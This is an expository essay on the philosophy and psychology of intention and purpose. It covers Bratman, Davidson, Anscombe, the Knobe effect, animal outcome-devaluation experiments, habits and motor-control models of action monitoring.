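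Psychologists have some evidence that settling the details of a plan affects what people do. Seebaß and colleagues describe "implementation intentions", which have the form "if this happens, I will do that". For example, a student who wants to do well in a test might decide that if her friend invites her to a party, she will say no at once. People who have made such plans are quicker to notice the situation and respond to it without another conscious decision.

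It is harder to say why a plan should bind us. Bratman denies that an intention is simply one more reason for doing what one intends. If it were, a person could make a foolish action reasonable just by deciding on it. He originally argued that people who stick to their plans get more of what they want in the long run. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a generally useful habit can still lead someone to do the wrong thing on a particular occasion.

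Bratman's theory fits intentions for the future best. Someone who is unexpectedly thrown a ball may catch it intentionally without having planned anything, and Bratman leaves open whether this requires an intention. If an intention is a representation that guides action, the catcher may well have one, because something has to direct their hand to the ball. Guiding an action is different from settling what to do, and Bratman's best-known argument relies on a case in which the two seem to conflict.

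### The Simple View and the video game

According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, a person who does A intentionally must intend to do A. Most people find this obvious at first. Bratman's counterexample begins with someone playing a video game in which she has to guide a missile into a target. The game is difficult and she doubts she will succeed, but she is skilled, and she hits the target in the way she was trying to. She surely hits it intentionally, and a defender of the Simple View can say that she intended to.

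Next, she plays two games of this kind at once, one with each hand. She misses target 2 and hits target 1, again intentionally. In the last version, someone has linked the games so that nobody can hit both targets. If she is about to hit both at the same time, the machines shut down. She knows this. But there is a reward for hitting either target, and trying for both gives her a better chance of hitting one, so she plays both games and hits target 1. Bratman argues as follows:

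1. She hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. She tries just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts. So if she intends to hit target 1, she also intends to hit target 2.
4. She knows that she cannot hit both, and it is irrational to have intentions that one knows one cannot carry out together.
5. So if the Simple View is true, she is irrational.
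6. She is not irrational, because playing both games is a sensible way to try for the reward. The Simple View is therefore false.

In Bratman's game, she aims at each target separately. She adjusts her aim at target 1 by looking at target 1, and she stops because she sees that she has hit it. This is a reason not to reject the first premise by saying that all she does intentionally is hit *one of the targets*. That description would be right if she had a single gun that she could aim only at the pair.

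A defender of the Simple View has a better chance of rejecting the fourth premise. Perhaps we should usually avoid conflicting intentions, but may have them when there is enough to gain. Bratman replies that the player gains nothing by *intending* to hit each target, since she only has to try to hit each one, and she can intend to try. He also doubts that intentions about the present could be exempt from a requirement that applies to intentions about the future, since beliefs about the present have to be as consistent as beliefs about the future.

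The comparison with beliefs is weaker than it looks. If the player believed that she would hit target 1 and also that she would hit target 2, at least one of her beliefs would be false, and she would gain nothing by having both. But aiming at both targets improves her chances of hitting one. Hugh McCann objected instead that Bratman has to introduce a second state, very like an intention, to explain what she is doing when she aims at a target she does not intend to hit.

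The player seems to have two guiding representations, one for each hand. Each represents a target being hit and controls how she moves that hand. If these are intentions, she intends to hit each target, and this case is not a counterexample to the Simple View. But then rational people may have intentions that they know they cannot all fulfil. That seems acceptable, because Bratman's reason for requiring consistency concerns plans, and the player does not plan on hitting either target. If she had arranged to spend the reward for target 1, say, she would be relying on hitting it, and it would be irrational to rely on hitting target 2 as well.

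Bratman's other examples challenge the Simple View more strongly. A skilled basketball player has to stop on his left foot to take a jump shot. If he has recently injured that foot and notices himself stopping on it, we might say that he does so intentionally, although he intends only to shoot. Similarly, a runner who is conscious of wearing down his sneakers, which are a family heirloom, may do so intentionally without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same view of the man who knowingly pumps poisoned water for his wages, and so disagrees with Anscombe.

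One can accommodate the jump shot by saying that the player represents the whole movement, including stopping on his left foot. This doesn't work for the sneakers or the poison, because neither the wear nor the deaths are part of what the agent is doing or its result. Anyone who thinks that the agent wears down the sneakers or causes the deaths intentionally must accept that people do some things intentionally without intending to do them. Even then, as Bratman holds, the agent is carrying out *some* intention, such as to run the race.

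### The carbon copier

The video-game player doubts that she will hit the target. Davidson used a different example to show that someone can act intentionally without believing he is succeeding. A man is writing on a stack of paper with carbon paper between the sheets, pressing hard to make ten legible copies. He doubts that the bottom copies are legible. If they are, he is making ten legible copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor believes that he is.

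Many philosophers have thought that intending to do something involves believing that one will do it. Paul Grice supported this view with an imaginary conversation. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When his friend says he will enjoy it, the man replies that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he may be in prison by the evening. The friend reasonably complains that he should have said so at the start. Grice concluded that, strictly speaking, a person intends to do something only if he is sure that he will do it.

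Davidson thought the man's remark was misleading but true. When we tell people what we intend, we usually entitle them to expect it, so we should warn them if we have doubts. It does not follow that the intention itself includes a belief. It also does not help to say that he really intends to go to the concert *if he is not in prison*. He will also miss it if he falls ill or the hall burns down, and if we add every such condition, we get something like "I intend to go if nothing prevents me", which is almost uninformative. Davidson contrasted this with genuine conditional intentions, such as intending to leave a party early if the music is too loud. Loud music would be a reason for leaving, whereas being in prison is not a reason for missing a concert.

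He also pointed out that reasons for intending to do something usually differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to take in sail, but the squall alone is no evidence that he will.

Those who think that intention requires belief can say that the copier intends only to *try* to make ten copies. But then he would have done everything he intended even if only three copies came out, and he would presumably disagree. Michael Thompson suggests that the copier does know he is making ten copies, because a person can be doing something he has not yet managed to do. If the tenth sheet is blank, the copier can go over the words again. Thompson's suggestion works well if the copier can check and correct the copies, but it is less convincing if he has only one chance and must post the stack without looking at it.

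The copier's intention represents ten legible copies and makes him press harder than he would for three, whether or not he believes that he is succeeding. Davidson agreed that an agent must know what he is doing under some description, and the copier does know that he is writing and pressing hard. An agent who is certain of failure is a different case. Davidson thought that nobody can intend to do what he believes is impossible. Bratman allows that someone may intend to do what he believes he will not do, but thinks this would usually be irrational.

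### Anscombe and practical knowledge

Anscombe's rival view is based on practical knowledge, the knowledge people have of what they are doing without watching themselves. The person at the window knows what she is doing without looking, though she may need to look to find out whether the window is moving.

A statement about one's own future can express either a prediction or an intention. "I'm going to sneeze" is normally a prediction, and the speaker might support it by mentioning a tickle in her nose. "I'm going to open the window" normally expresses an intention, and the speaker would support it by saying why she wants the window open. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe used her question "Why?" to tell the two kinds of statement apart.

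The shopper's list illustrates how practical knowledge differs from the knowledge the detective gets by watching. The shopper is supposed to follow the list, so if he has written "butter" and comes home with margarine, he can't correct the mistake by changing the word to "margarine".

Grice objected to the idea that people can know what they are going to do without evidence, calling it "licensed wishful thinking". Someone who decides to leap across a wide chasm does not know, just by deciding, that she will reach the other side. One reply is that practical knowledge depends on know-how. If someone who knows how to open windows intends to open one and succeeds, her success is no accident. But this reply does not cover a man trying to make ten carbon copies, who has the skill and still does not know whether he is making ten.

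Anscombe described practical knowledge as "the cause of what it understands", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she did not mean that this knowledge sets the body in motion. Some of her followers conclude that an intention is not an inner state that causes movement.

Thompson argues for this conclusion from everyday explanations. If the person is crossing the room to get to the window, we can say that she is doing so because she *intends* to open the window, or because she *is opening* the window, although she has not touched it yet. Thompson thinks that both explanations work because intending to do something is already being on the way to doing it. English speakers also say "she is visiting the zoo next Thursday" about someone who has not bought a ticket. On this view, we do not need to posit a separate state that exists before the action and causes it.

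The theory neatly explains why people intend to do things rather than simply intending that things be so. It does not easily account for intentions that require no preparation, such as an intention to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, or for more complicated ones. Someone who intends to have either wine or dessert, but not both, is not obviously on the way to doing anything in particular.

*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both Thompson's approach and the view that an intention is a plan-like state. It proposes that someone who acts with the intention of opening a window is either opening it intentionally or performing a failed version of that action, and that these two cases have no state of intention in common. But suppose two people each push on a window, and one of the windows is stuck. Until the other window moves, they push in the same way and would give the same answer if we asked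 what they were doing. This is easy to explain if they both have a representation of an open window that guides their pushing, but needs some other explanation if they have no such state in common.

The guiding representation also explains part of what Anscombe noticed. The person at the window has to look to find out whether she is succeeding, but not to find out what she is trying to do, because a representation of the open window is already directing her arm.

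Mistakes are another reason to think that intentions are states of this kind. Suppose someone intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. She is no longer walking home by the shortest route, and if she has gone far enough, she no longer can. It is hard to see how her intention could consist in being on the way to something that is now impossible. Yet the turn is wrong only because she still intends to take the shortest route.

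## Purposes as representations of wanted consequences

The walker who took a wrong turn intends to get home by the shortest route. If someone asked her why, she might say that a storm is coming and she wants to stay dry. Staying dry is a consequence she wants from her walk, and her representation of that consequence is her purpose.

Castelfranchi (2014), in *For a science of layered mechanisms*, similarly distinguishes the aim of an action from the doings the agent plans in order to achieve it, although he treats both as layers of one intention. In his example, someone's aim is to be in Naples tomorrow, and the doings include going to the station and buying a ticket. He holds that every intention has both layers, so nobody intends to do anything without wanting some outcome from it.

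### Motives, wishes and functions

The motives detectives look for are often purposes, such as getting an inheritance. But Anscombe noticed that some motives concern the past. A man who kills his brother's murderer in revenge acts because of something that has already happened, and he may want nothing further to come of the death. His motive explains the killing but is not a purpose.

A wish can exist without any action. As Castelfranchi (2022) points out in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, someone who wishes for a sunny day can only wait and hope for it. Other outcomes, such as winning a lottery, are partly up to us. Huoranszki (2023) observes in *Intentional Actions and Final Causes* that a person can buy a lottery ticket intentionally but cannot win intentionally, however much she wants to. Winning can still be her purpose, because she bought the ticket in order to win. If she had only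 hoped her favourite numbers would come up, without buying a ticket, winning would have been a mere wish.

A purpose can therefore concern something that the agent does not control, but she must think that her action might help to bring it about. Anscombe imagined someone who says he is going upstairs to get his camera. When he hears that the camera is in the cellar, he replies that he knows, but is going upstairs to get it anyway. We no longer understand what he means, because he does not seem to think that going upstairs will get him the camera.

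Functions differ from purposes because nobody has to represent them. Blinking protects the eyes and probably evolved because it did, but people rarely blink in order to protect their eyes. According to Castelfranchi, a behaviour has a function when one of its effects helps keep that behaviour going, and even deliberate actions can have functions that the agent is unaware of.

Castelfranchi also separates goals from mere expectations. A practised driver who brakes at a red light expects the car to slow down, and will notice if it doesn't. The red light may have triggered both the movement and the expectation, without her starting from the goal of a slower car and looking for a way to achieve it. She represents the consequence either way, but it is her purpose only if she brakes because she wants it.

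### Chains of purposes

Anscombe used the phrase "the intention with which" for the further aim someone has in acting. An agent often has several such aims, each a means to the next. The person at the window wants to cool the room so that she can sleep, and wants to sleep so that she will do well at an interview in the morning.

She wants the middle parts of the chain only because of what comes later. If she found she could sleep just as well in a hot room, she would stop caring about the temperature. She doesn't have to think about the interview while she pushes the handle. Her intention guides her arm, while her purpose explains why she chose to open the window and what would make her change her mind. If she heard a hailstorm start, she might leave the window shut and turn on a fan.

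Aristotle argued that such chains must end somewhere, because if we wanted everything only for the sake of something else, our desires would be empty. Anscombe added that the agent's last answer to "Why?" has to show what she finds desirable. If a man said he wanted a saucer of mud, but for nothing in particular, we would not understand him. He could make sense of it by telling us what he saw as good about having the mud, and we would then not need to ask what it was for.

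An action may have more than one chain. The person at the window might want both to sleep and to get rid of the smell of cooking. Getting rid of the smell is not one of her purposes just because she expects it to go and will be glad when it does. Castelfranchi distinguishes such outcomes from those that motivate an agent, which he describes as necessary and sufficient for her to act. This condition is too strict, because either aim alone might have been enough to make her open the window, in which case neither was necessary. A better test is what she would do if one of the outcomes failed to occur. If the smell stayed and she opened a second window, getting rid of it was probably one of her purposes.

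### Side effects

The open window may also let in noise from the street. If the person foresees the noise but does not open the window in order to let it in, the noise is a side effect. She would do nothing to restore it if the street fell silent. The doctrine of double effect relies on the difference between purposes and foreseen side effects.

Philosophers disagree about whether people bring about side effects intentionally. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, investigated what people would ordinarily say. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits but will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company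 starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

Of those who read the first version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill and sends a squad to the top of it. When the order moved the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, and when it moved them out, 30% said he did so intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

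The result is puzzling because the chairman seems to have the same attitude towards the environment in both stories. He represents the effect on the environment, but it is neither the result he intends nor a consequence he wants. If doing something intentionally requires an intention or purpose that represents it, he neither harms nor helps the environment intentionally.

*The Knobe Effect* lists many replications of this asymmetry, with other stories, in other cultures and at other ages. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the chairman story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger difference: 90.5% said that he harmed the environment intentionally, and 7.5% that he helped it intentionally. The gap was about 20 percentage points smaller among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration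 background, and about 11 points larger among managers than among other respondents. These group comparisons were exploratory, so they need confirmation.

### Explaining the asymmetry

Knobe thinks that moral judgements are part of how we apply the concept of intentional action. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman replied that he had shown something about the word "intentionally" but not about the concept. They suggested that, in everyday conversation, saying the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally would imply that he was not to blame. Others, including Thomas Nadelhoffer, think that the wish to blame the chairman distorts people's judgement of what he did.

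The German data count against the simplest version of the idea that people call the harm intentional in order to blame him. The 110 respondents who said he did *not* harm the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 6, so people can blame him without calling the harm intentional. Those who called it intentional gave him 5.3, but this does not show which judgement came first.

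Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, proposes an explanation that does not depend on morality. People see the harm as a cost that the chairman accepts in return for profit, and they think of such costs as intentionally incurred. In one of his examples, a man wants the largest smoothie in a shop and doesn't care that it now costs a dollar more. Most people say that he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but they are less inclined to say that he intentionally got a free commemorative cup that came with the drink.

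However, the man pays the extra dollar in order to get the smoothie, so paying is a means rather than a side effect. Harming the environment is not a means to the chairman's profits, because the programme would make just as much money if the environment escaped harm. Machery's example therefore does not show that people treat costs that are only side effects in the same way.

Knobe later suggested that people compare the chairman with what they expect of someone in his position. He told Yale Scientific that we expect people not to want to harm the environment, and even to try to help it. By that standard, the chairman seems surprisingly willing to do harm in one story and surprisingly unwilling to help in the other, though he is equally indifferent in both.

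Whichever explanation is right, the experiments do not show that people think the chairman has the *purpose* of harming the environment. In Knobe's experiment responding to Adams and Steadman, most people again said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but far fewer said that harming it was his intention. People seem to use "intentionally" for some effects they do not think the agent was aiming at. An account of intention and purpose can allow for this, as long as it does not claim to explain every ordinary use of the word "intentionally".

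### Things done for their own sake

Some intentional actions seem to have no purpose. Huoranszki mentions crossing one's arms or fidgeting with a pen during a talk. People also hum, dance and skim stones across a lake. If we ask them why, they may say "for no particular reason", which Anscombe accepted as an answer to her "Why?" question.

A person who enjoys dancing usually wants to dance, not just to have a pleasant feeling that she could equally well get from a pill. This is a reason to doubt that the purpose of all these actions is pleasure. Castelfranchi makes a similar point about shame. We usually try to make a good impression because we want people to think well of us, not to avoid the unpleasant feeling of shame, even though avoiding it may reinforce what we do.

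Rosalind Hursthouse described some harder cases in 1991, which she called "arational" actions. In a fit of hatred, a woman scratches out the eyes in a photograph of her enemy, though she does not believe this will hurt the enemy. Other people jump for joy, or ruffle someone's hair out of affection. Hursthouse argued that these people act intentionally, but because they are in the grip of an emotion and not because they think the action will achieve anything.

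Relieving her anger does not seem to be her purpose, because then she should be willing to consider a long walk or a cold shower instead, and in her rage only the photograph will do. It seems true that she wants to scratch out the eyes and knows that moving her nails across the paper is the way to do it. But the scratched-out eyes are the result of her action and not a further consequence, so this explanation identifies an intention but not a purpose.

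Huoranszki thinks that purposeless actions are possible only for agents who also act for purposes. He argues that we cannot imagine someone who does everything for its own sake, because one cannot understand what it is to do something for no further end without first understanding what it is to do one thing in order to get another. This may be right, but an agent could learn the difference between means and ends within a single action. A dancer lifts her foot in order to complete a step, even if she wants nothing from the dance. At most, the argument shows that every agent must sometimes act as a means to *something*, not that each of her intentional actions has a purpose.

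It is therefore better to treat purposes as common but optional. Castelfranchi's claim that every intention involves a motivating outcome remains true if that outcome can be the result itself, such as the scratched photograph, or simply the dancing.

### Purposes without representations

The teleological theories of Scott Sehon and George Wilson do not treat purposes as mental causes of action. Sehon holds that we identify an action's goal by asking which goal would make the most sense of the action in the agent's circumstances. Wilson starts from the way an agent directs her movements at an objective.

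Arthur Collins proposed a different version in 1984, which Grigore examines in *Explaining Actions* (2022). Collins began with how a body keeps its temperature steady by compensating for heat and cold. A helmsman behaves similarly when he corrects for each gust and current to keep the boat on course. Collins explained these movements by their outcome, the steady course, together with the helmsman's readiness to compensate for anything that threatened it. He did not deny that people usually want the outcomes they achieve, but he thought that we are not mentioning this wanting when we give the reason for an action.

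Most actions look less like steering. A person who flips a switch to turn on a light is not correcting for anything. Collins answered that if the switch had failed, the person would have done something else, such as trying another lamp, and that we imply this when we say the person flipped the switch in order to have light.

Grigore objects that a constant outcome under changing conditions might be a coincidence, so Collins needs to say more about what counts as compensating. For example, a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever we push it, but it has no purpose. Actions that never achieve their outcome are another problem. Someone might spend years trying to capture a unicorn, finding a way round each obstacle she meets. Unicorns don't exist, so no capture ever occurs, and a capture cannot be what explains her efforts. We also need to say why she is after a unicorn and not,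 for instance, a white horse. The natural answer is that she represents a unicorn.

Ruth Millikan's theory connects purposes with biological functions. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, explains a simplified version of it with the example of Ashwin, who buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. Buying lilies has the function of cheering people up if it has done so in the past and if those successes help to explain why Ashwin does it now. Sarah's liking lilies is a reason for his action because such purchases succeeded in the past only when the recipient liked lilies. One objection is that people often do things that nobody has done before. Millikan can answer that new actions come from a general mechanism for acting on beliefs and desires, and that this mechanism has a long history.

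Butterfill argues that Millikan's theory cannot explain a certain kind of irrational action. Tom wants to impress his passenger, Ayesha, and overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action is irrational because this fact, in his own view, counts against it. On Millikan's theory, an agent's reasons are among the conditions under which his action would normally succeed, and Ayesha's being unimpressed could not be one of those conditions. Butterfill concludes that theories like Millikan's fit some purposive actions, but that other purposive actions depend on the agent's own view of his reasons.

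Tom resembles Anscombe's man with the camera, and if he is sure that overtaking won't impress Ayesha, one might doubt whether he does it *in order to* impress her. In any case, the dispute Butterfill describes is mainly about reasons. Both sides assume that Ashwin intends to cheer Sarah up, and disagree about what makes Sarah's liking lilies his reason for buying them. An agent could represent the outcome he wants without thinking of his reasons as reasons, so Millikan's theory need not exclude represented purposes.

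Huoranszki objects more directly that if purposes required prior representations, we would have to attribute such representations to spiders and bees, which he finds incredible. But we could say that a spider's web-building has a function even though the spider has no purpose in building it. To decide between these descriptions, we need evidence about what controls an animal's behaviour, and psychologists have developed a way to get it.

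### Changing the value of an outcome

In 1990 Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. The action must depend on a belief that it will bring about some outcome, and on a desire for that outcome. They defend the proposal in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They point out that evolution makes much behaviour look sensible in an animal's natural surroundings, so we learn more by putting the animal in situations where its behaviour no longer has the usual outcomes.

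It is hard to test for a belief or a desire by itself because, as Bennett (1991) notes in *How to read minds in behavior*, behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. Experimenters can deal with this by changing one at a time. To test whether a trained rat believes that pressing a lever brings food, they can give it the food whether or not it presses. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* reports that animals then press less, which suggests that they had been tracking the connection between pressing and food.

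To test for the desire, experimenters change how much the animal values the outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this in two experiments with hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters gave one group an aversion to the food from the lever and a control group an aversion to the other food.
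3. They then let both groups press the lever, which no longer produced any food.

In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control group. The lever produced nothing during the test, so they could not have learned then that pressing led to a food they now disliked. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. If the original training had merely strengthened a tendency to press when they saw the lever, the later aversion should have made no difference. The comparison with the control group rules out the possibility that an aversion to just any food would have reduced pressing. In the second experiment, the two foods alternated within each session, so the rats encountered both in the same surroundings. This makes it less likely that they were reacting only to an association between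 the surroundings and the food.

Rats do not always adjust so readily. Butterfill describes an experiment in which a rat with a new aversion to sugar solution at first presses the lever as vigorously as ever, and stops only when it encounters the solution again. He infers that it acted for the sake of the solution until it discovered that it no longer liked it. But if the rat gets the solution by pressing the lever, it might just learn that pressing now has an unpleasant effect. Better evidence comes from experiments reviewed in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). After a single illness, rats pressed less in a test without sugar only if they had tasted the sugar again beforehand. Adams and Dickinson's rats became ill several times, so they could taste the food again after it first made them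 sick.

Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and pressing a lever (or the reverse), and rewarded them with sugar solution in one 30-minute session. They made eight of the rats ill straight away and the other eight six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off the sugar. In a test the next day, the first group performed the second action less often than the other group, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second. The researchers think that an action immediately before a reward is partly controlled by a simpler process, in which signals of food directly encourage or discourage approach. So if an animal becomes less willing to do the last thing before it eats, this alone does not show that the animal did it as a means to an end.

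When the test does work, it shows that a representation of a particular outcome, and of its current value, affects what the rat does. That is close to having a purpose, because the rat seems to press the lever for the food. The test does not show that the rat is conscious of the food's value, that it can think about its reasons, or that its representation has the same structure as the human belief that pressing a lever produces sugar.

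A negative result is harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry. If experimenters then make the rats thirsty instead, the rats adjust their behaviour only if they have previously had the chance to drink the solution while thirsty. A researcher who did not know this might conclude that the rats had no desire for the solution.

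Heyes and Dickinson are more confident about pigeons that peck at a light which signals food. In one experiment, pecking at the light cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the light again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had understood the effect of pecking, getting food without pecking should have encouraged it to keep holding back, but getting the food led it to peck again.

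### Habits

After long training, rats may keep pressing a lever for food that they would now refuse to eat. Psychologists call this a habit. According to Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021), the surroundings trigger a habitual response without any representation of the outcome.

Habits depend on more than the amount of practice. Bouton reports that rats in an ordinary lever-pressing task can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses. When he and his colleagues rewarded rats only during a 30-second tone, the rats were still sensitive to the food's value after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses. About half the tones passed without a reward. When rats could earn food during every tone, they formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once its outcome becomes predictable.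 He also found that an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make a habitual response sensitive to its outcome again, so a habit does not seem to erase what the animal knows about it.

A person who has opened the same window every morning for years may open it on a freezing day before she notices the cold. She still seems to intend to open it, since she pushes harder if it sticks. But she no longer wants a cooler room, and would have left the window shut if she had stopped to think. So she may still have the intention to open the window without the purpose it used to serve.

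It is hard to show experimentally that a response is a habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that rats' pressing depended on the food's value after 16 training sessions but not after 31, as expected if they had formed a habit. But rats with only two or eight sessions were also insensitive to the food's value, and they had hardly had time to form a habit.

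The evidence for people is weaker still. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to changes in an outcome's value. Two were attempts to repeat the only published study that had found such an effect. The tasks may be bad at detecting habits, or people in a laboratory may keep thinking about what their responses are for. De Wit and colleagues also questioned whether people with compulsions have unusually strong habits when they keep responding for an outcome that has lost its value. They may instead have trouble using their goals to control what they do.

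## How agents check what they do against what they intend

Monitoring an action consists of comparing what one does with what one intends, and correcting or stopping when they differ. Someone who opens a window out of habit still compares the window's position with the position she intends, even if she no longer wants a cooler room.

Some simple machines monitor in this sense. A feedback controller senses the current state of a system and subtracts it from the desired state (Campbell, Lin and Krapp, 2025, *A control engineering perspective on the advantages of efference copies*). It then issues a command that reduces the difference, called the error. A car's cruise control, for example, opens the throttle when the speed falls below the setting.

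Sensory feedback alone is not enough to control an arm, because signals from the eyes and muscles take time to reach the brain. By the time a person sees where her moving hand is, it has already moved further. Limanowski (2026) points out in *Cortical candidates for self-other distinction based on visual and action cues* that the brain can avoid this delay by predicting the effects of a movement and correcting the errors it expects.

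### Predicting a movement

According to a widely used theory of motor control, the brain contains models of the body and its surroundings. An *inverse model* turns a desired outcome into motor commands, the signals that make muscles contract. A *forward model* predicts the outcome of a command from an *efference copy*, a copy of the command sent to the muscles. A *comparator* is a process that compares two representations, such as a prediction and sensory feedback, and registers any difference.

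Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, describe two comparisons. One is between the prediction and the desired outcome, and can take place before the hand moves. The other is between the prediction and the feedback that the movement produces. Suppose the person at the window reaches for the handle, and feedback arrives a tenth of a second late. The numbers here are only illustrative:

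1. The target is her hand on the handle, 50 cm from where the hand starts.
2. The inverse model prepares a command. The forward model predicts that this command would carry the hand only 46 cm, so the inverse model strengthens it before the hand moves.
3. During the reach, the forward model predicts that the hand has travelled 30 cm. It has actually travelled 27 cm, because her sleeve is tight.
4. A tenth of a second later, feedback about the 27 cm arrives. The forward model now predicts 40 cm, but the comparator uses the earlier prediction of 30 cm, which concerns the same moment as the feedback. It registers that the hand was 3 cm short.
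5. If the hand is still 3 cm short, it has now travelled 37 cm. The inverse model therefore issues a command for the remaining 13 cm, rather than for 10 cm.
6. Her fingers touch the handle. What she feels matches the target, and the reach ends.

Without the forward model, her brain would have treated the late report of 27 cm as current and sent the hand another 23 cm. The hand would have overshot the handle by 10 cm.

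The prediction and the target have different directions of fit. A wrong prediction leads to a new prediction, much as a false belief should give way to a true one, whereas a missed target leads to another movement. For example, after an amputation, many people feel at first that they can move the missing limb, but later lose this ability. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps issuing commands to the limb and the forward model keeps predicting movement, but that, because no movement follows, the model gradually changes until it predicts none. Only the comparison with the target checks what the person does against what she intends. If someone outside helps her open a window by pulling it, it will open faster than she predicted, but still as she intended.

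People can also notice that a movement does not match what they intend and be unable to correct it. Patients with an "anarchic hand" have a hand that moves against their will. One patient picked up a pencil and scribbled with her right hand, and complained that it would not do what she wanted. Blakemore and colleagues think that the sight of an object triggers such movements, and that the patient's current intention no longer suppresses them.

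Parts of the theory are still in dispute. According to *Audiomotor prediction errors drive speech adaptation*, it is an open question whether predictions come from a copy of the motor command or from a higher-level plan. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* contrasts the standard theory, in which the forward model is a separate aid to movement, with "predictive processing" theories, in which it produces the movement itself. On such theories, people can remove a prediction error either by changing the prediction or by acting so that it comes true, which *Active inference and speech motor control* calls active inference. A prediction can then serve as a target, but these theories still need to explain why the person whose hand is not yet on the handle moves her arm, whereas an amputee eventually changes the prediction.

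Neuroscientists have not conclusively located the comparator. Limanowski discusses three brain areas that might compare seen movements with motor signals. It is hard to tell whether these areas receive motor signals at all or only compare what a person sees with what she feels in her muscles and joints.

### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

Reaching for a handle is a small part of what the person at the window is doing. In 2008 Elisabeth Pacherie proposed a model with three levels of intention, each monitoring something different. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019) restate and revise it in *Intentions*.

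A *distal intention* is close to what Bratman means by a plan. The person might form one at breakfast, when she decides to air the room at noon. On Bratman's view, another intention replaces it when the time comes to act. In Pacherie's model, it persists during the action and provides rational control, which means making sure that what happens doesn't go against the agent's reasons for acting. If smoke from a neighbour's bonfire starts to drift in, the person should reconsider, even if the window is opening smoothly.

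A *proximal intention* ties the plan to the present situation, in this case to this handle at this moment. It combines the plan with what the agent perceives and what she knows how to do. She uses it to monitor the immediate goal, so if a flowerpot on the sill blocks the window, she moves the pot.

A *motor intention* represents the movement in a form that the motor system can use directly. It keeps the movement smooth and precise, usually automatically and very fast. The correction for the tight sleeve happens at this level.

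The division between levels is less neat than this suggests. Mylopoulos and Pacherie assign the checking of unexpected side effects to distal intentions, while Keestra (2014), in *Sculpting the space of actions*, reads Pacherie's earlier papers as assigning it to proximal ones. The distinction between proximal and distal also does not match the one between intention and purpose. The intention that guides the push is roughly the proximal one, and the person's purpose belongs with her reasons, at the distal level, but at breakfast she could form a distal intention simply to open the window, with no further aim.

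Chiara Brozzo objects that motor intentions are not intentions, because people have little conscious access to them, do not combine them with beliefs in reasoning, and do not make them consistent with other plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that proximal intentions constrain motor intentions from the start, and that monitoring at all three levels normally removes any conflict that develops. This shows that motor intentions are unlikely to conflict with the agent's plans for long, but not that they are intentions. The more neutral name "motor representations" avoids the issue.

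The revised model changes the relation between the levels. Pacherie's original model drew on the idea of a visual system for action that is largely closed to general knowledge. Later evidence suggests it is more open. In a 2008 experiment, McIntosh and Lashley found that people's knowledge of a matchbox brand affected how they grasped the box. They used two familiar British brands, one 25% larger than the other, and made replicas in the wrong sizes. When people reached for a small replica of the larger brand, they opened their hands wider than for a genuine box of the same size.

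Mylopoulos and Pacherie also favour the view that a higher-level intention *biases* the levels below it without determining them. An intention to pick up a cup makes some movements more likely than others, but it does not specify the grip, the force or the angle of the wrist, which attention and perception help to settle. So a clumsy grip may be consistent with everything the person's proximal intention represents, and if she corrects it, the correction must come from the motor level.

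### How intentions connect with movements

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that some motor representations represent outcomes such as grasping, not just what joints and muscles do. Some signs of motor activity accompany grasping whether someone uses a hand, a mouth or reverse pliers, which grip when the hand opens. If the person at the window both intends to grasp the handle and has a motor representation of grasping it, two representations direct the same movement.

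These representations probably differ in format, as a line on a map differs from written directions for the same route. Butterfill and Sinigaglia think that intentions, unlike motor representations, can serve as premises and conclusions in reasoning. But a person can act effectively only if the two fit together, and this should not happen merely by chance. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the question of how it happens the interface problem.

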